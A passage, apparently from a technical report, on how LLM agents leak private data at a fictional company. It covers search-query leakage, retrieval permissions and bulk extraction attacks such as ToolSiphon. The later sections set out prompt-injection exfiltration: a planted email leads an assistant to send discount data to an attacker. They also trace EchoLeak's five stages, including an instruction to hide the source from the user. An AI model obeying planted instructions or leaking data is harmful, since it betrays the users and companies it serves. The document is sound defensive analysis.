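The agent receives the larger of the direct and mosaic penalties. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.2 to the search containing "15%" by itself, 0.4 to the earlier searches, and 0.9 to all of them together. The direct penalty is 0 and the mosaic penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent is penalized 0.4. If the earlier searches had already scored 0.9, the new one would add no penalty, because it would not have raised the probability.

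Both parts were needed. Leakage was 15.1% with only the direct penalty, and 14.5% when the researchers penalised only what a batch revealed in combination with earlier ones. The number of chains solved barely changed.

One weakness of this experiment is that StepFun-3.5-Flash wrote the list of private facts, labelled the classifier's training data and acted as both observer and judge, so the agent might have learned to evade that particular model. Gurung and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on 100 chains with Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge, though still with StepFun's list of facts. Opus found leakage in 52.0% of tasks before training, 75.7% after training for success alone and 14.3% after privacy-aware training, compared with StepFun's 38.3%, 49.7% and 7.3% on the same chains. Both models ranked the three conditions in the same order, but Opus, the stronger observer, found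 about twice as much leakage after privacy-aware training.

Opus also identified the research questions in 75.7% of tasks even after the agent's privacy-aware training, compared with 19.0% for StepFun. This training therefore does little to hide from a capable observer that a company is looking for a new supplier or a firm to buy.

A much simpler control is to delete names from queries before the agent sends them. Gurung and colleagues did this with standard software that recognises named entities, such as people, organisations, dates and amounts. One filter removed the company's name and any entities the agent had seen in private documents. It cut the original model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of chains solved. A stricter filter removed every recognised entity and cut leakage to 3.8%, but chains solved fell from 48.7% to 42.5%, since a search often needs a public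 name. For the privacy-trained model, the two filters lowered leakage to 2.0% and 1.1%. A company that cannot retrain its model could get much of the benefit from the first filter.

It is uncertain how well the training would work for other agents. The researchers used one search program, ran each training condition once and trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Two other small models also leaked far less after privacy-aware training than after training for success alone. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B-IT, had hardly searched the web before training, so its leakage rose from 0.7% to 3.7% as it learned to do the task.

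The observer in these tests also sees every query from a single task, in order. A real observer might see only some of them, or see them mixed with other people's searches. But an observer may not need the queries at all. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) considers an internet provider that sees only which server addresses an agent contacts and when. Research agents visit 70 to 140 domains, which leaves a distinctive pattern, and deleting names from queries does not hide which sites they visit. By the paper's own measure of similarity, the attack recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, and it remained effective when the observer saw only part of the traffic.

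### Clicks and filters

Websites can also learn from what an agent does once it arrives. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a 2026 paper on websites that infer agents' private context, points out that a user's conversation history and the agent's memory influence which pages it chooses to open. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studies the resulting disclosures on Amazon and eBay. In one example, a user with diabetes wants glucose test strips and has recently divorced. The shop needs to know about the strips but not the divorce, which the agent could reveal in four ways:

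| | Stated outright | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed** | Searches for strips "for recently divorced women" | Searches for strips for a "single mom" |
| **Clicked or scrolled** | Selects a "Recently Divorced" filter | Browses party supplies for single mothers |

Roh and colleagues ran 180 shopping tasks on two agent programs with three OpenAI models, 1,080 runs in all. They conclude that agents reveal five times as much through behaviour as through text. That ratio comes from tests of GPT-4o on Amazon with the Browser-Use program, where the model made 905 outright disclosures through clicks and other actions and 182 through typing. Including implied disclosures raises the totals to 950 and 507, a ratio of less than two to one. On eBay, the same model and program made more outright disclosures through typing than through clicks. The ratio varies a good deal, but a filter that checks only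 typed text would miss many disclosures.

The counts also include some harmless details. In the glucose example, the user says they want strips with Bluetooth, but Roh and colleagues class this as irrelevant to the task. An agent that selects a Bluetooth filter is arguably doing what the user asked. In a sample of search queries, the models mostly withheld irrelevant health details and revealed lifestyle preferences.

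In a small manual test of commercial products, Perplexity's Comet browser pasted an entire forwarded email, including a history of childhood abuse, into the search box of a therapist directory. In their shopping tests, the researchers found no disclosures of irrelevant information by ChatGPT Atlas or Brave's browsing agent.

### When a tool receives more than the task needs

An agent can also send surplus data to a recipient the user chose, as in the auditing example of Lin and colleagues. They call this data over-exposure and attribute it partly to tools that return whole records when a task needs only a few fields. The model then has to separate the necessary fields from the rest, and often does not. In test runs where over-exposure occurred, 79.57% of the transmitted fields were surplus, including passwords or similar credentials and customer data in bulk. Over-exposure occurred in 41.83%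 of runs with social messaging tools but only 4.70% of runs with data analysis tools.

The testing software AgentRaft looks for these leaks before an agent handles real data. It first compares the types of data that tools accept and return to map which tools can pass data to which others. A language model then removes links that make no practical sense. For each route from a source to an outside recipient, AgentRaft writes realistic requests and marks in advance which fields the user wants to send. It records what the recipient gets, and three language models vote on whether the task would have failed without each field that wasn't marked.

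AgentRaft flagged 319 routes as leaking in four purpose-built agents, and people confirmed 295 of them. In one of these agents, AgentRaft found 75 of 76 known leaking routes with 150 requests, while randomly written requests found fewer than a fifth after 300. The comparison favours AgentRaft somewhat, because the 76 routes came from its own earlier results. Even so, testing each route systematically is likely to find problems that a few trial conversations would miss.

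### Data minimisation

The obvious remedy is data minimisation, which Lahjouji and Colaco describe as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. European data protection law already contains this principle. For an agent, it means putting less information into each search or tool call, but someone has to decide what the task requires.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, treat this as an optimisation problem in which privacy is maximised while usefulness stays above a fixed minimum. Their software can remove each sensitive item in a prompt, generalise it (replacing "New York" with "a city in the U.S.", for instance) or keep it. It starts with the most private version and restores detail step by step until the model's response is good enough.

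On real chatbot prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the sensitive items entirely and needed only 5.7% in full. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% in full. Much of what people disclose is therefore unnecessary, at least when they use a strong model. However, the models were poor at predicting which items they needed, and often generalised details they could have done without.

This search cannot directly protect a live request to an outside model, because it evaluates each version against the response to the full prompt, and the outside model would have to receive the private details to produce that response. A practical control has to estimate in advance what the recipient needs.

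*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and removes details the tools don't need. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent's request to the weather service includes the full name and address of a cancer hospital. The software replaces these with "New York, NY", which is enough for a forecast. It can also delete optional fields, insert placeholders or shorten values such as coordinates.

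In a first test of three older models on 20 everyday tasks, between 81% and 88% of tool calls contained at least one unnecessary sensitive item. An explicit privacy instruction reduced this to 36.0% for GPT-4o, but only to 76.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. But when Roh and colleagues told a shopping agent not to use irrelevant information, in a test with 13 user profiles, its oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore.

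To measure the effect of rewriting, Li and Xu give each unnecessary item a sensitivity score from 1 to 4, multiply it by a factor for how little the user can trust the recipient, and add up the results. For an outside weather service with a factor of 1, the hospital's name scores 4 and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10, which rewriting reduces to 0. Across 307 tool calls by three models, the software reduced the total by 81.2% to 92.0%.

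Those percentages cover only the items that the software detects. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a name recogniser raised this to 73.9%. The score also treats each item separately, so it does not count facts that several harmless items reveal together. The basic version also leaves the body of an email unchanged, because an email tool needs a body. An optional language model can check each sensitive item in the text, which adds about 0.8 seconds per call.

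Minimisation affects the result little when the sensitive detail is incidental, as in the weather example, but much more when the request depends on that detail. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks through simulated tools, 16 still produced equivalent results after minimisation. The other four all involved maps, and failed because the software had removed an address that the map service needed. Someone who wants directions to a cancer hospital has to tell the map service where they are going, or accept directions to the neighbourhood. *PromptPET* (2026) proposes mixing false details into a query and correcting for them afterwards, but a map service would still receive the real destination among the false ones.

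The engineer's request at Tarn Scales falls between these cases. The assistant can leave out the failure rate and probably Orrin's name, and still find other suppliers. But it has to mention force sensors, so a search provider that recognises the company's traffic can tell that Tarn Scales is looking for them. If that is also secret, the assistant needs a supplier list it can search inside the company.

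An operator can also remove unnecessary details before the agent sees them, so that it cannot reveal them by typing or clicking. When Roh and colleagues did this, task success rose in most settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell in only one, by 3.3 points. But they knew in advance which details were irrelevant because they had written the tasks. A company agent may discover what it needs only after it starts reading, so its operator has to limit both what it can fetch and what it sends.

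## Permission to retrieve: access rules and bulk extraction

Limits on retrieval are more dependable than rules about what an agent may say or send, because an agent cannot leak a document it never fetches, while a model has to apply the rules correctly every time. The basic limit is that the agent fetches only what its user may read. A vector store does not enforce this by default. In the parental leave example, the medical note scores 0.73 whether a personnel manager or a salesman asks.

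Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this mismatch the relevance-authorization gap. For a user *u*, a question *q* and a collection *D*, they define secure retrieval as returning the set

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where θ is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy. An ordinary similarity search applies only the first condition. In their tests, three fictional departments shared a system holding 300 documents, and users from one department asked for another's material. Without a permission check, at least 98% of these searches returned a forbidden chunk. With a check, none did. Everyday rates would be lower, because most employees don't spend the day asking for other departments' documents.

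### How a chunk loses its access list

At Tarn Scales, the document server keeps an access-control list for each file, which records the users and groups who may read it. The list for the file with the medical note contains only the personnel department. The note can still reach a salesman:

1. A connector signs in to the document server with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account can read every folder, since its job is to index them all.
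2. The connector downloads the file's text but not its access-control list.
3. The pipeline indexes the text in chunks, none of which records who may read it.
4. The salesman asks whether anyone has started parental leave early. The vector store returns the note, and the model includes the colleague's name and medical reason in its answer.

If a salesman without permission tried to open a file, the server would refuse. But he could still retrieve its text through the index, which holds a copy without the file's access rule.

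The fix is to copy the access list to every chunk at ingestion, but the protection then depends on the quality of the labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, built a test system with 192 documents, where permission filtering blocked forbidden documents as long as the labels were complete. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone, the model again copied protected passages word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed avoids this leak but hides some documents from people entitled to them. That error is easier to discover, because people complain when they can't find a document they need but are unlikely to report one they shouldn't have seen.

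OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, included vector and embedding weaknesses in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The entry covers unauthorised access, poisoning, embedding inversion, and leaks between tenants, which are customers or departments that share a system but must not see each other's data.

### Where to check permission

The easiest check to add to an existing system is a filter after the search. Suppose an engineer at Tarn Scales asks why so many balances are coming back for repair. The software fetches the ten nearest chunks and discards the eight that the engineer may not read, which come from customer contracts, board papers and personnel files. That leaves two. The chunks that explain the fault are ranked 11th, 12th and 14th, so the search doesn't fetch them, even though the engineer may read them.

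If permission is unrelated to relevance and a user may read a share *p* of the collection, filtering the results of a search for *k* chunks by permission leaves *k* × *p* on average. For a user who may read 20% of the collection, a top-ten search leaves 10 × 0.2 = 2 chunks, and the software would have to fetch about 50 to end up with ten. For a user who may read only 2%, a top-ten search leaves nothing in 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of cases. A nearly empty result can also suggest to the user that restricted documents cover the subject.

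Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with a filter that ran after the search. Even though the search fetched five times as many chunks as it needed, the share of relevant material in the first five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 chunks to 10% with 1,000 chunks and 0.2% with 50,000. The loss would probably be smaller in a real collection, because a department's questions tend to match its own documents.

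The filter kept every forbidden chunk from the user in those tests. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rohith Namboothiri in which retrieving material before checking permissions exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. The two studies may count exposure differently, since a forbidden chunk can pass through a reranker, a cache or a log before a late filter removes it.

Filtering before the search avoids both problems. The vector store considers only chunks whose labels match the user, so the engineer gets the ten nearest permitted chunks. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of memory that several people share through an agent, tested this order and found no forbidden items in 200,000 sets of retrieved items, while 82% of sets from an unrestricted search contained at least one. Filtering first also found more of what users were entitled to see, presumably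 because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. It did no better than filtering after a 20-item search, but each test had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the list. Filtering afterward may therefore be good enough where restricted documents are rare.

These checks add little delay. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, filtering by label added 5.5 milliseconds to a search. Also confirming the user's identity and permissions brought the total to about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer. The store must support filtering during the search, and not all stores do.

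A company can also give each tenant a separate index, or a namespace (a named partition within a shared store). Another tenant's chunks can then appear in the results only if the software searches the wrong partition. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that gives each tenant its own section of a database, so that an operator can delete a departing tenant's data with one command. This arrangement suits unrelated customers better than colleagues, whose permissions overlap. A document that three departments share needs three copies or an additional index, and a question that spans departments needs several searches. Duplicating the whole system for each tenant costs even more, because a tenant who asks two questions a week needs the same equipment as a busy one.

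Some newer schemes build the access policy into the embeddings instead. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes one that rotates the embeddings differently for each policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy.

Row-level security enforces permissions inside a relational database, which stores data in tables and can often store embeddings too. An administrator attaches a permission rule to a table, and the database applies it to every query, even if the programmer who wrote the query forgot about permissions. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared a single PostgreSQL database with a simulated system that kept embeddings and permissions apart. Across 1,000 queries with simulated filter bugs, the split system leaked data in 0.2% of queries and the single database in none.

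That result illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because the leakage rate depends on the bugs the researchers chose to simulate. The permission condition is also part of the query they print, so a programmer could still leave it out. A true row-level rule would remove that risk, but only if the agent connects with an ordinary account, since PostgreSQL normally exempts administrators and table owners from such rules.

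The single database was faster when a query combined similarity with tenant and category, taking 0.46 milliseconds against 1.77. Budigi and Sirigiri tested with 50,000 documents, but they expect specialised vector stores to remain faster for plain similarity searches over 100 million documents. They measured speed but not how many of the right documents each query found. Large stores usually save time with an approximate search that examines only part of the collection. If the database applies the permission rule after that search, it can lose results just as a late filter does.

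| Design | Main cost | Search quality | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Extra chunks to fetch | Falls as the permitted share shrinks | Too few results, or forbidden text in logs and caches |
| Filter before the search | Labels on every chunk and a store that can use them | Full, among permitted chunks | Missing or outdated labels |
| Separate index per tenant | More infrastructure and duplicate documents | Full within an index, weaker across several | A search of the wrong index |
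| Row-level security | Keeping embeddings in a relational database | Depends on when the database applies the rule | An agent account that is exempt from the rule |

In all four designs, ordinary software makes the access decision, so an attacker can't get the model to reveal a chunk it never received. Arceo and Narsing tried 90 prompt injections. Without the permission check, 62% to 80% of them retrieved another department's data, and with it, none did.

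*ARBITER* (2025) instead uses a language model to filter questions and answers according to the user's role. This works considerably better than no filter, but Liu and colleagues report that it was 85% accurate over 389 queries and that a simple fixed filter did slightly better. An error rate of 15% is far too high for personnel files. A model may still help by suggesting labels for old, unlabeled documents, if a person checks the sensitive ones.

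### When permissions change

Copying an access list into an index creates a second list that can go out of date. Suppose the connector at Tarn Scales refreshes the index every night. An engineer who moves to sales at nine in the morning loses access to the design files on the server immediately, but could still retrieve their contents through the assistant until that night's refresh.

If the pipeline labels chunks with groups rather than individual names, and the software looks up the user's groups when each question arrives, the engineer's transfer takes effect without any change to the index. If the access list on a document changes, though, the pipeline still has to update every chunk from that document. For very sensitive files, the software can check each result with the original server before passing it to the model, though this slows the answer.

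An agent's memory needs the same care, because a summary saved last week can remain after the permission it relied on has ended. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies agents that keep retrieving revoked policies from memory. One defence it tests is a filter that returns only records not marked as revoked, which works only if the memory system exposes that status. At Tarn Scales, a saved summary of a design file would need the file's access label and a link back to the file, so that a later change could be applied to the summary too.

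Deleting a record from a vector store can leave its embedding on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into Chroma, a popular open-source vector store, and deleted 500 with the normal command. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. The FAISS index they tested has no deletion command. They couldn't read the files of Weaviate, a third product, in the same way, but its disk use grew slightly after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings remained there too.

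An employee with only a chat window cannot exploit this, because an attacker needs the raw files or a backup and must then reconstruct the text from the embeddings. But a company that has promised to erase someone's data can't treat an empty search result as proof of deletion. It has to rebuild the index and let old backups expire. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, which works only if no copy of the key survives. They found that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a small database that could hold such keys, can leave the key recoverable on disk.

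### Whose permission the agent uses

Correct labels in the index don't help if the agent also searches live systems with its own account. The personnel system, for instance, accepts the agent's service account and returns files that the salesman could not open himself, even when nobody has deceived the agent. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

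To keep users from retrieving data they aren't allowed to see, the agent must pass on the user's identity with each call, and the tool must apply that user's permissions. Many tools seem unprepared for this. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 4,626 tools that give agents access to information. For 56.2% of them, the documentation described no control finer than access to the whole tool. Some of those tools may have undocumented controls, so the researchers also had a coding agent inspect the code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. It found no finer control in 76.2% of them. The service behind a plugin may still restrict what the plugin's credentials can reach, but it can't tell users apart if they all share the same credentials.

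Where the check runs also matters, because a user can skip a check that runs on their own computer by altering the software. Arceo and Narsing therefore run searches and tool calls on the server. In their tests, this added about three seconds per request, much more than the permission check itself added.

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, which makes it harder to keep track of the user. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether an agent that accepts a task acts with the authority of whoever delegated it, with its own, or with neither. A cautious rule is to allow only what everyone in the chain may do. Suppose the assistant at Tarn Scales passes the salesman's question about pay to a payroll agent. The permitted records would be

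*P*(salesman) ∩ *P*(assistant) ∩ *P*(payroll agent)

where ∩ keeps only the records that all three may read. The payroll agent can read every salary and the salesman only his own, so the answer contains one salary. If the payroll agent checked only that the request came from the assistant, the salesman could learn everyone's.

When a request passes through a chain of agents, the last agent needs a reliable way to identify the user who started it. Tallam describes a design by Prakash (2026) in which the request carries a signed token. Each agent adds a link that can narrow the permission, and a service can check the whole chain in about 0.05 milliseconds. The reference implementations rejected all 600 attempted attacks. The design controls who may read each record, but it doesn't control what a user may learn by combining several permitted records.

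Permission can also end partway through a task. Many systems issue tokens that expire after a set time, which suits people better than agents. An agent that performs 10 operations a second with a five-minute token could perform up to 3,000 operations after someone revokes its access. Parakhin (2026), whose work Tallam also describes, proposes that permission expire after a set number of operations instead. With a limit of 25, the agent could perform at most 25 more at any speed. Checking permission more often adds some delay, and with either kind of token, data the agent has already read stays in its context.

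### Vector stores open to the internet

All these checks work only when people reach the data through the agent, but some companies leave the vector store itself open to the internet. The security company UpGuard (2025) examined exposed Chroma databases and warned that anonymous visitors can read and change the contents of any that run without authentication. It found that these were much less common than older kinds of exposed database, but that their number was growing.

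LeakIX scans the internet for exposed systems, including vector databases such as Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus. Its report *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) mentions uranium mining documents that anyone could search. Such scans show that some companies leave their stores exposed, but not what share do, since they can't count the stores that are properly hidden. Requiring a login and keeping the store on a private network is a simple, standard fix.

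### Copying a collection one question at a time

Correct permissions alone do not prevent bulk extraction. A support engineer at Tarn Scales is allowed to ask about any repair guide, but the company would not want someone to take all of them to a competitor. The agent makes copying easier because it will answer questions all day.

Researchers had shown by 2024 that repeated questions could recover private documents from RAG systems. RAG-Thief, an attack from that year, used each answer to guide the next question. IKEA, published in 2025, used harmless-looking questions instead of explicit requests for the text. Zang and colleagues point out that these attacks relied on a question reaching the search system more or less as written. An agent, however, decides which tool to use and then writes its own search terms. It may search the wrong collection, or reduce a detailed description of symptoms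 to "headache" and retrieve the same few records again.

ToolSiphon is an attack designed for use against AI agents. The attacker has an ordinary account, sees only the agent's final answers and knows roughly what the target tool does. In the easier version, the attacker also has rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. In the harder version, the attacker guesses what those tools might be. ToolSiphon bases its questions on what distinguishes the target from similar tools. It then builds new questions from specific names and values in earlier answers. The agent is likely to keep these in its search terms, which leads it towards records it has not yet revealed.

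The researchers tested ToolSiphon on six collections, including medical consultations, marketing emails and legal texts. Each collection had 200 records and 200 questions. The agent had ten tools and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. A record counted as recovered if a language model judged that the attacker's copy preserved its core information. Human reviewers found few errors in those judgements.

ToolSiphon recovered an average of 74.3% of records in the easier version and 66.3% in the harder one. The strongest earlier method, which the researchers adapted for agents, recovered 47.0% and 42.2% and made little progress after 50 to 70 questions. ToolSiphon also worked on private test agents that the researchers built on three commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPTs.

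Several common defences reduced the losses without stopping them. The figures here are for the easier version:

- **Keyword filter:** Blocking questions with words such as "copy" or "repeat" lowered recovery from 82% to 77% for medical records and from 59% to 58% for emails. ToolSiphon has little need of such words.
- **Instructions to the agent:** Telling the agent to refuse extraction requests lowered recovery to 58% for medical records, 42% for emails and 63% for legal texts.
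- **Intent detection:** A language model that looked for suspicious questions did better than the keyword filter. It still missed many, because the purpose shows in the series of questions rather than in any one of them.
- **Output filter:** Blocking answers that overlapped heavily with the source text helped, especially with medical records, but paraphrases got through.

### Testing for a single document

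In membership inference, unlike extraction, the attacker already has a document, or suspects it exists, and wants to know whether the collection contains it. According to Mu and colleagues, attackers look for signs that it does in the system's responses, such as confidence scores. The attacker copies nothing, but the document's presence can itself be a secret. If a clinic's collection includes a person's record, that person has probably been a patient there.

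Xu and colleagues list several defences that suppress these signs. One general approach, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single document affects the results much. Its strength depends on a number ε, with a lower ε giving more privacy. Apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one document can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72.

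A service may set this limit separately for each account, but accounts can work together. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyses a service that adds fresh noise to the similarity scores for every query. When *k* accounts pool their results, much of the noise cancels out, and the effective limit grows to roughly √*k* × ε. With ε = 1, ten accounts raise it to 3.16 and fifty to 7.07. The factor e^ε rises from 2.7 for one account to about 24 for ten and nearly 1,200 for fifty, although no account has exceeded its own limit.

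The result applies to accounts that search the same index, and it covers retrieval, not the text the model writes afterwards. A service without such noise is even easier to attack, because the attacker doesn't have to average it out.

### Limits on questions and quotations

A limit on the number of questions (a query budget) protects large collections much better than small ones. When the researchers kept ToolSiphon at 200 questions and enlarged the collection from 200 to 500 records, its coverage held roughly steady, so it must have extracted more than one record per question. Coverage fell when they enlarged the collection further to 1,000 records.

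Suppose an attacker at Tarn Scales gains two new records per question and the assistant allows 50 questions a day per account. Copying 100,000 records would take at least 50,000 questions, or 1,000 days with one account and 50 days with twenty. But one account could copy most of a collection of 200 repair guides within four days, even at ToolSiphon's slower measured rate of about three records for every four questions.

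Distributed questioning is harder inside a company, where each account belongs to a named employee and an attacker would need accomplices or stolen passwords. On a public service, as Burnat points out, accounts are easy to get. The operator therefore needs a limit for the whole collection as well as one for each account.

Many monitoring systems compare a user's activity with a baseline, such as the usual number of questions in that job. A patient attacker can stay below the baseline by asking, for example, ten questions each working day, which adds up to 200 in a month. The number of different records an account has drawn on should be more revealing, because ordinary users keep asking about the same subjects. Zang and colleagues compared ToolSiphon with ordinary medical questions put to the same tool.

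| Source of questions | Records recovered with 200 questions | With 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions written by a model | 21% | 33% |
| HealthQA, a public set of health questions | 24% | 39% |
| MedQA, a set of expert-level questions | 41% | 53% |
| ToolSiphon, easier version | 82% | Not tested |

The gap is wide enough to be useful, but MedQA also shows that a diligent expert would look more suspicious than a casual user. A company would have to count over months rather than days, and have someone ask the user before it blocks anything. It could also combine counts across accounts that ask related questions. Burnat has a method for estimating how many accounts are cooperating, but it may fail when an attacker makes them behave differently.

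Limits on verbatim output address a narrower problem, the copying of protected text. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words found in a protected source. Without the filter, models under normal retrieval copied passages of 20 tokens or more in 64.1% to 89.1% of cases. The filter reduced this to zero. Yet an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, compared with 3.3% after a single question. A one-question test would therefore have greatly overstated the filter's protection. Such a filter may be worthwhile for a publisher worried about copied prose, but it will not protect a salary or a failure rate, which can be stated in a few words.

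Few studies so far test defences against an attacker who asks several questions. Of the 118 defence studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions, and 16 considered attackers who were authorised users.

Permissions were the only firm limit on extraction in Zang and colleagues' experiments. They divided three collections into three membership levels and had the tool check the account's level before each search. Across the nine combinations they tried, the ToolSiphon attack recovered about 69% of the records the attacker's level could access and nothing above that level. A support engineer who can read only the repair guides for one product line could still copy most of those guides, but none of the others.

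## How planted text makes an agent send data out

Permission checks do little to stop an outsider who can give the agent instructions, because the agent carries them out with an employee's permissions. Suppose a stranger sends the sales inbox at Tarn Scales an email that appears to ask about a balance but also contains instructions for the assistant. On Friday, the sales manager asks the assistant to summarize the week's enquiries. It reads the stranger's email along with the rest, follows the instructions, looks up the company's discounts for its largest customers, and sends them to the stranger's server. Every permission check passes because the manager is allowed to see those discounts.

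### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains which agents are open to this kind of theft. Willison is a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". His trifecta consists of three capabilities, and the full argument adds a premise about the model:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. It also reads untrusted content, which is anything an attacker could have written.
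3. It can send data somewhere the attacker can see it.
4. Its model sometimes follows instructions in the content it reads, no matter who wrote them.
5. An attacker can therefore plant instructions that make the agent send private data out.

Companies usually deploy an agent to work with private data, so they can narrow its access but rarely remove it. The Tarn Scales assistant doesn't need personnel files to summarise sales enquiries, and an attacker using a planted email could steal less if it couldn't read them. The assistant would still have access to the mailbox, which holds quotes, contracts and password-reset messages.

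Untrusted content is hard to exclude because anyone can send an email, and strangers can also write web pages, support tickets and calendar invitations. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's official connector for agents, which supplied all three capabilities in a single tool. It could read bug reports that anyone may file, read private code and publish changes. The capabilities can also come from separate tools, so an employee who adds a harmless-looking connector may give an agent all three without noticing.

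An agent can send data out by causing software to load an image or a web page, because the address in the request can contain data. In May 2026, Willison described a leak of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Copilot Cowork let the agent email its own user without approval, and the email could include an image stored on an outside server. When the user opened the email, the request for the image sent data to that server.

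The premise about the model is the most open to dispute. Willison and NIST both trace the problem to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. OWASP reached a similar view in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026). But developers can train a model to give the user's request priority. If planted instructions worked only once in a million attempts, few companies would worry about them, even if the flaw remained.

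Willison doubts that filters will catch enough prompt injection attacks to make agents secure. He notes that detection products often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. An *Economist* article suggested that AI developers should overbuild like Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison objected that this doesn't suit security, because flaws in iron occur by chance, while an attacker will look for the rare input that gets through. How much his objection matters depends on how often current models follow planted text and how many attempts an attacker gets.

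### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta drew a design rule from Willison's argument. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the following properties in one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

- A: the agent processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

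An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. For the assistant that reads the sales inbox, the rule gives Tarn Scales these options:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from known senders | It misses enquiries from new customers |
| B | It reads new enquiries but no older mail or customer records | It can't say what a customer bought before |
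| C | It drafts replies for a person to send, runs no web searches and displays no outside images | Staff have to check and send each reply |

Reading mail only from known senders can still let in planted text, because an attacker may break into a customer's mailbox or a colleague may forward a stranger's message. Removing private data from a sales inbox is difficult, since the enquiries themselves may be confidential. The third option seems the most practical there.

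Human approval works only if the person pays attention to what they are approving. Willison reports that Anthropic paid 1,053 developers to take part in sessions and secretly replaced one permission request in each with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic ran the study to promote an automatic alternative, and people may take less care in a paid test than with their own company's data. Even so, a manager who approves dozens of routine drafts a day could easily approve one that contains the discount list. Meta acknowledges this weakness, giving the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

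The rule applies to a session, so an agent may change its properties during a task if the change breaks the path from planted text through private data to the outside. Meta's example is an agent that browses the web first, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Planted text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Starting a new session clears the context, but an agent might have saved the planted text in long-term memory, in which case the new session would begin with untrusted content that nobody has accounted for.

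Meta also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The web search that revealed Orrin's failure rate was such a mistake. The rule also restricts a whole session even if only one document in it is sensitive. Research designs such as CaMeL and FIDES instead restrict individual pieces of data.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three capabilities in January 2025, when researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data through it with a single email. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It allowed a zero-click attack, in which the victim need not open, click or approve anything. An employee only had to go on using Copilot for ordinary work. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack through five stages, and at each one a defence failed or was missing:

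1. The attacker sent the employee an email whose instructions looked like a normal business request to a human reader. Microsoft's XPIA classifier, which looks for injected prompts, let it through. Ordinary mail filters had no malware to find.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot's search fetched the email along with internal files. Microsoft had no barrier that kept outside mail apart from internal documents in the prompt.
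3. The model followed the instructions and picked out sensitive information from its context. No check outside the model asked whether the employee had requested this. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the instructions came from.
4. Copilot wrote the information into the address of an image in its answer. A filter removed outside links written in the usual format, but missed a less common one.
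5. The employee's browser requested the image automatically. A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load material from, would have blocked the attacker's server. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches addresses on request, and this service passed the data on.

The employee might have noticed a broken image, but no sign of theft. If the content security policy had worked, the attack could still have succeeded with one click from the employee, because Copilot could put the same address in an ordinary link. Fixing the link filter would have stopped both versions, at least until someone found another format it missed.

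The first three stages involved either telling harmless text from harmful text or mixing the two in one prompt. The last two involved conventional software with fixed rules, which Microsoft could correct precisely. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, which leaves the model just as likely to follow planted text.

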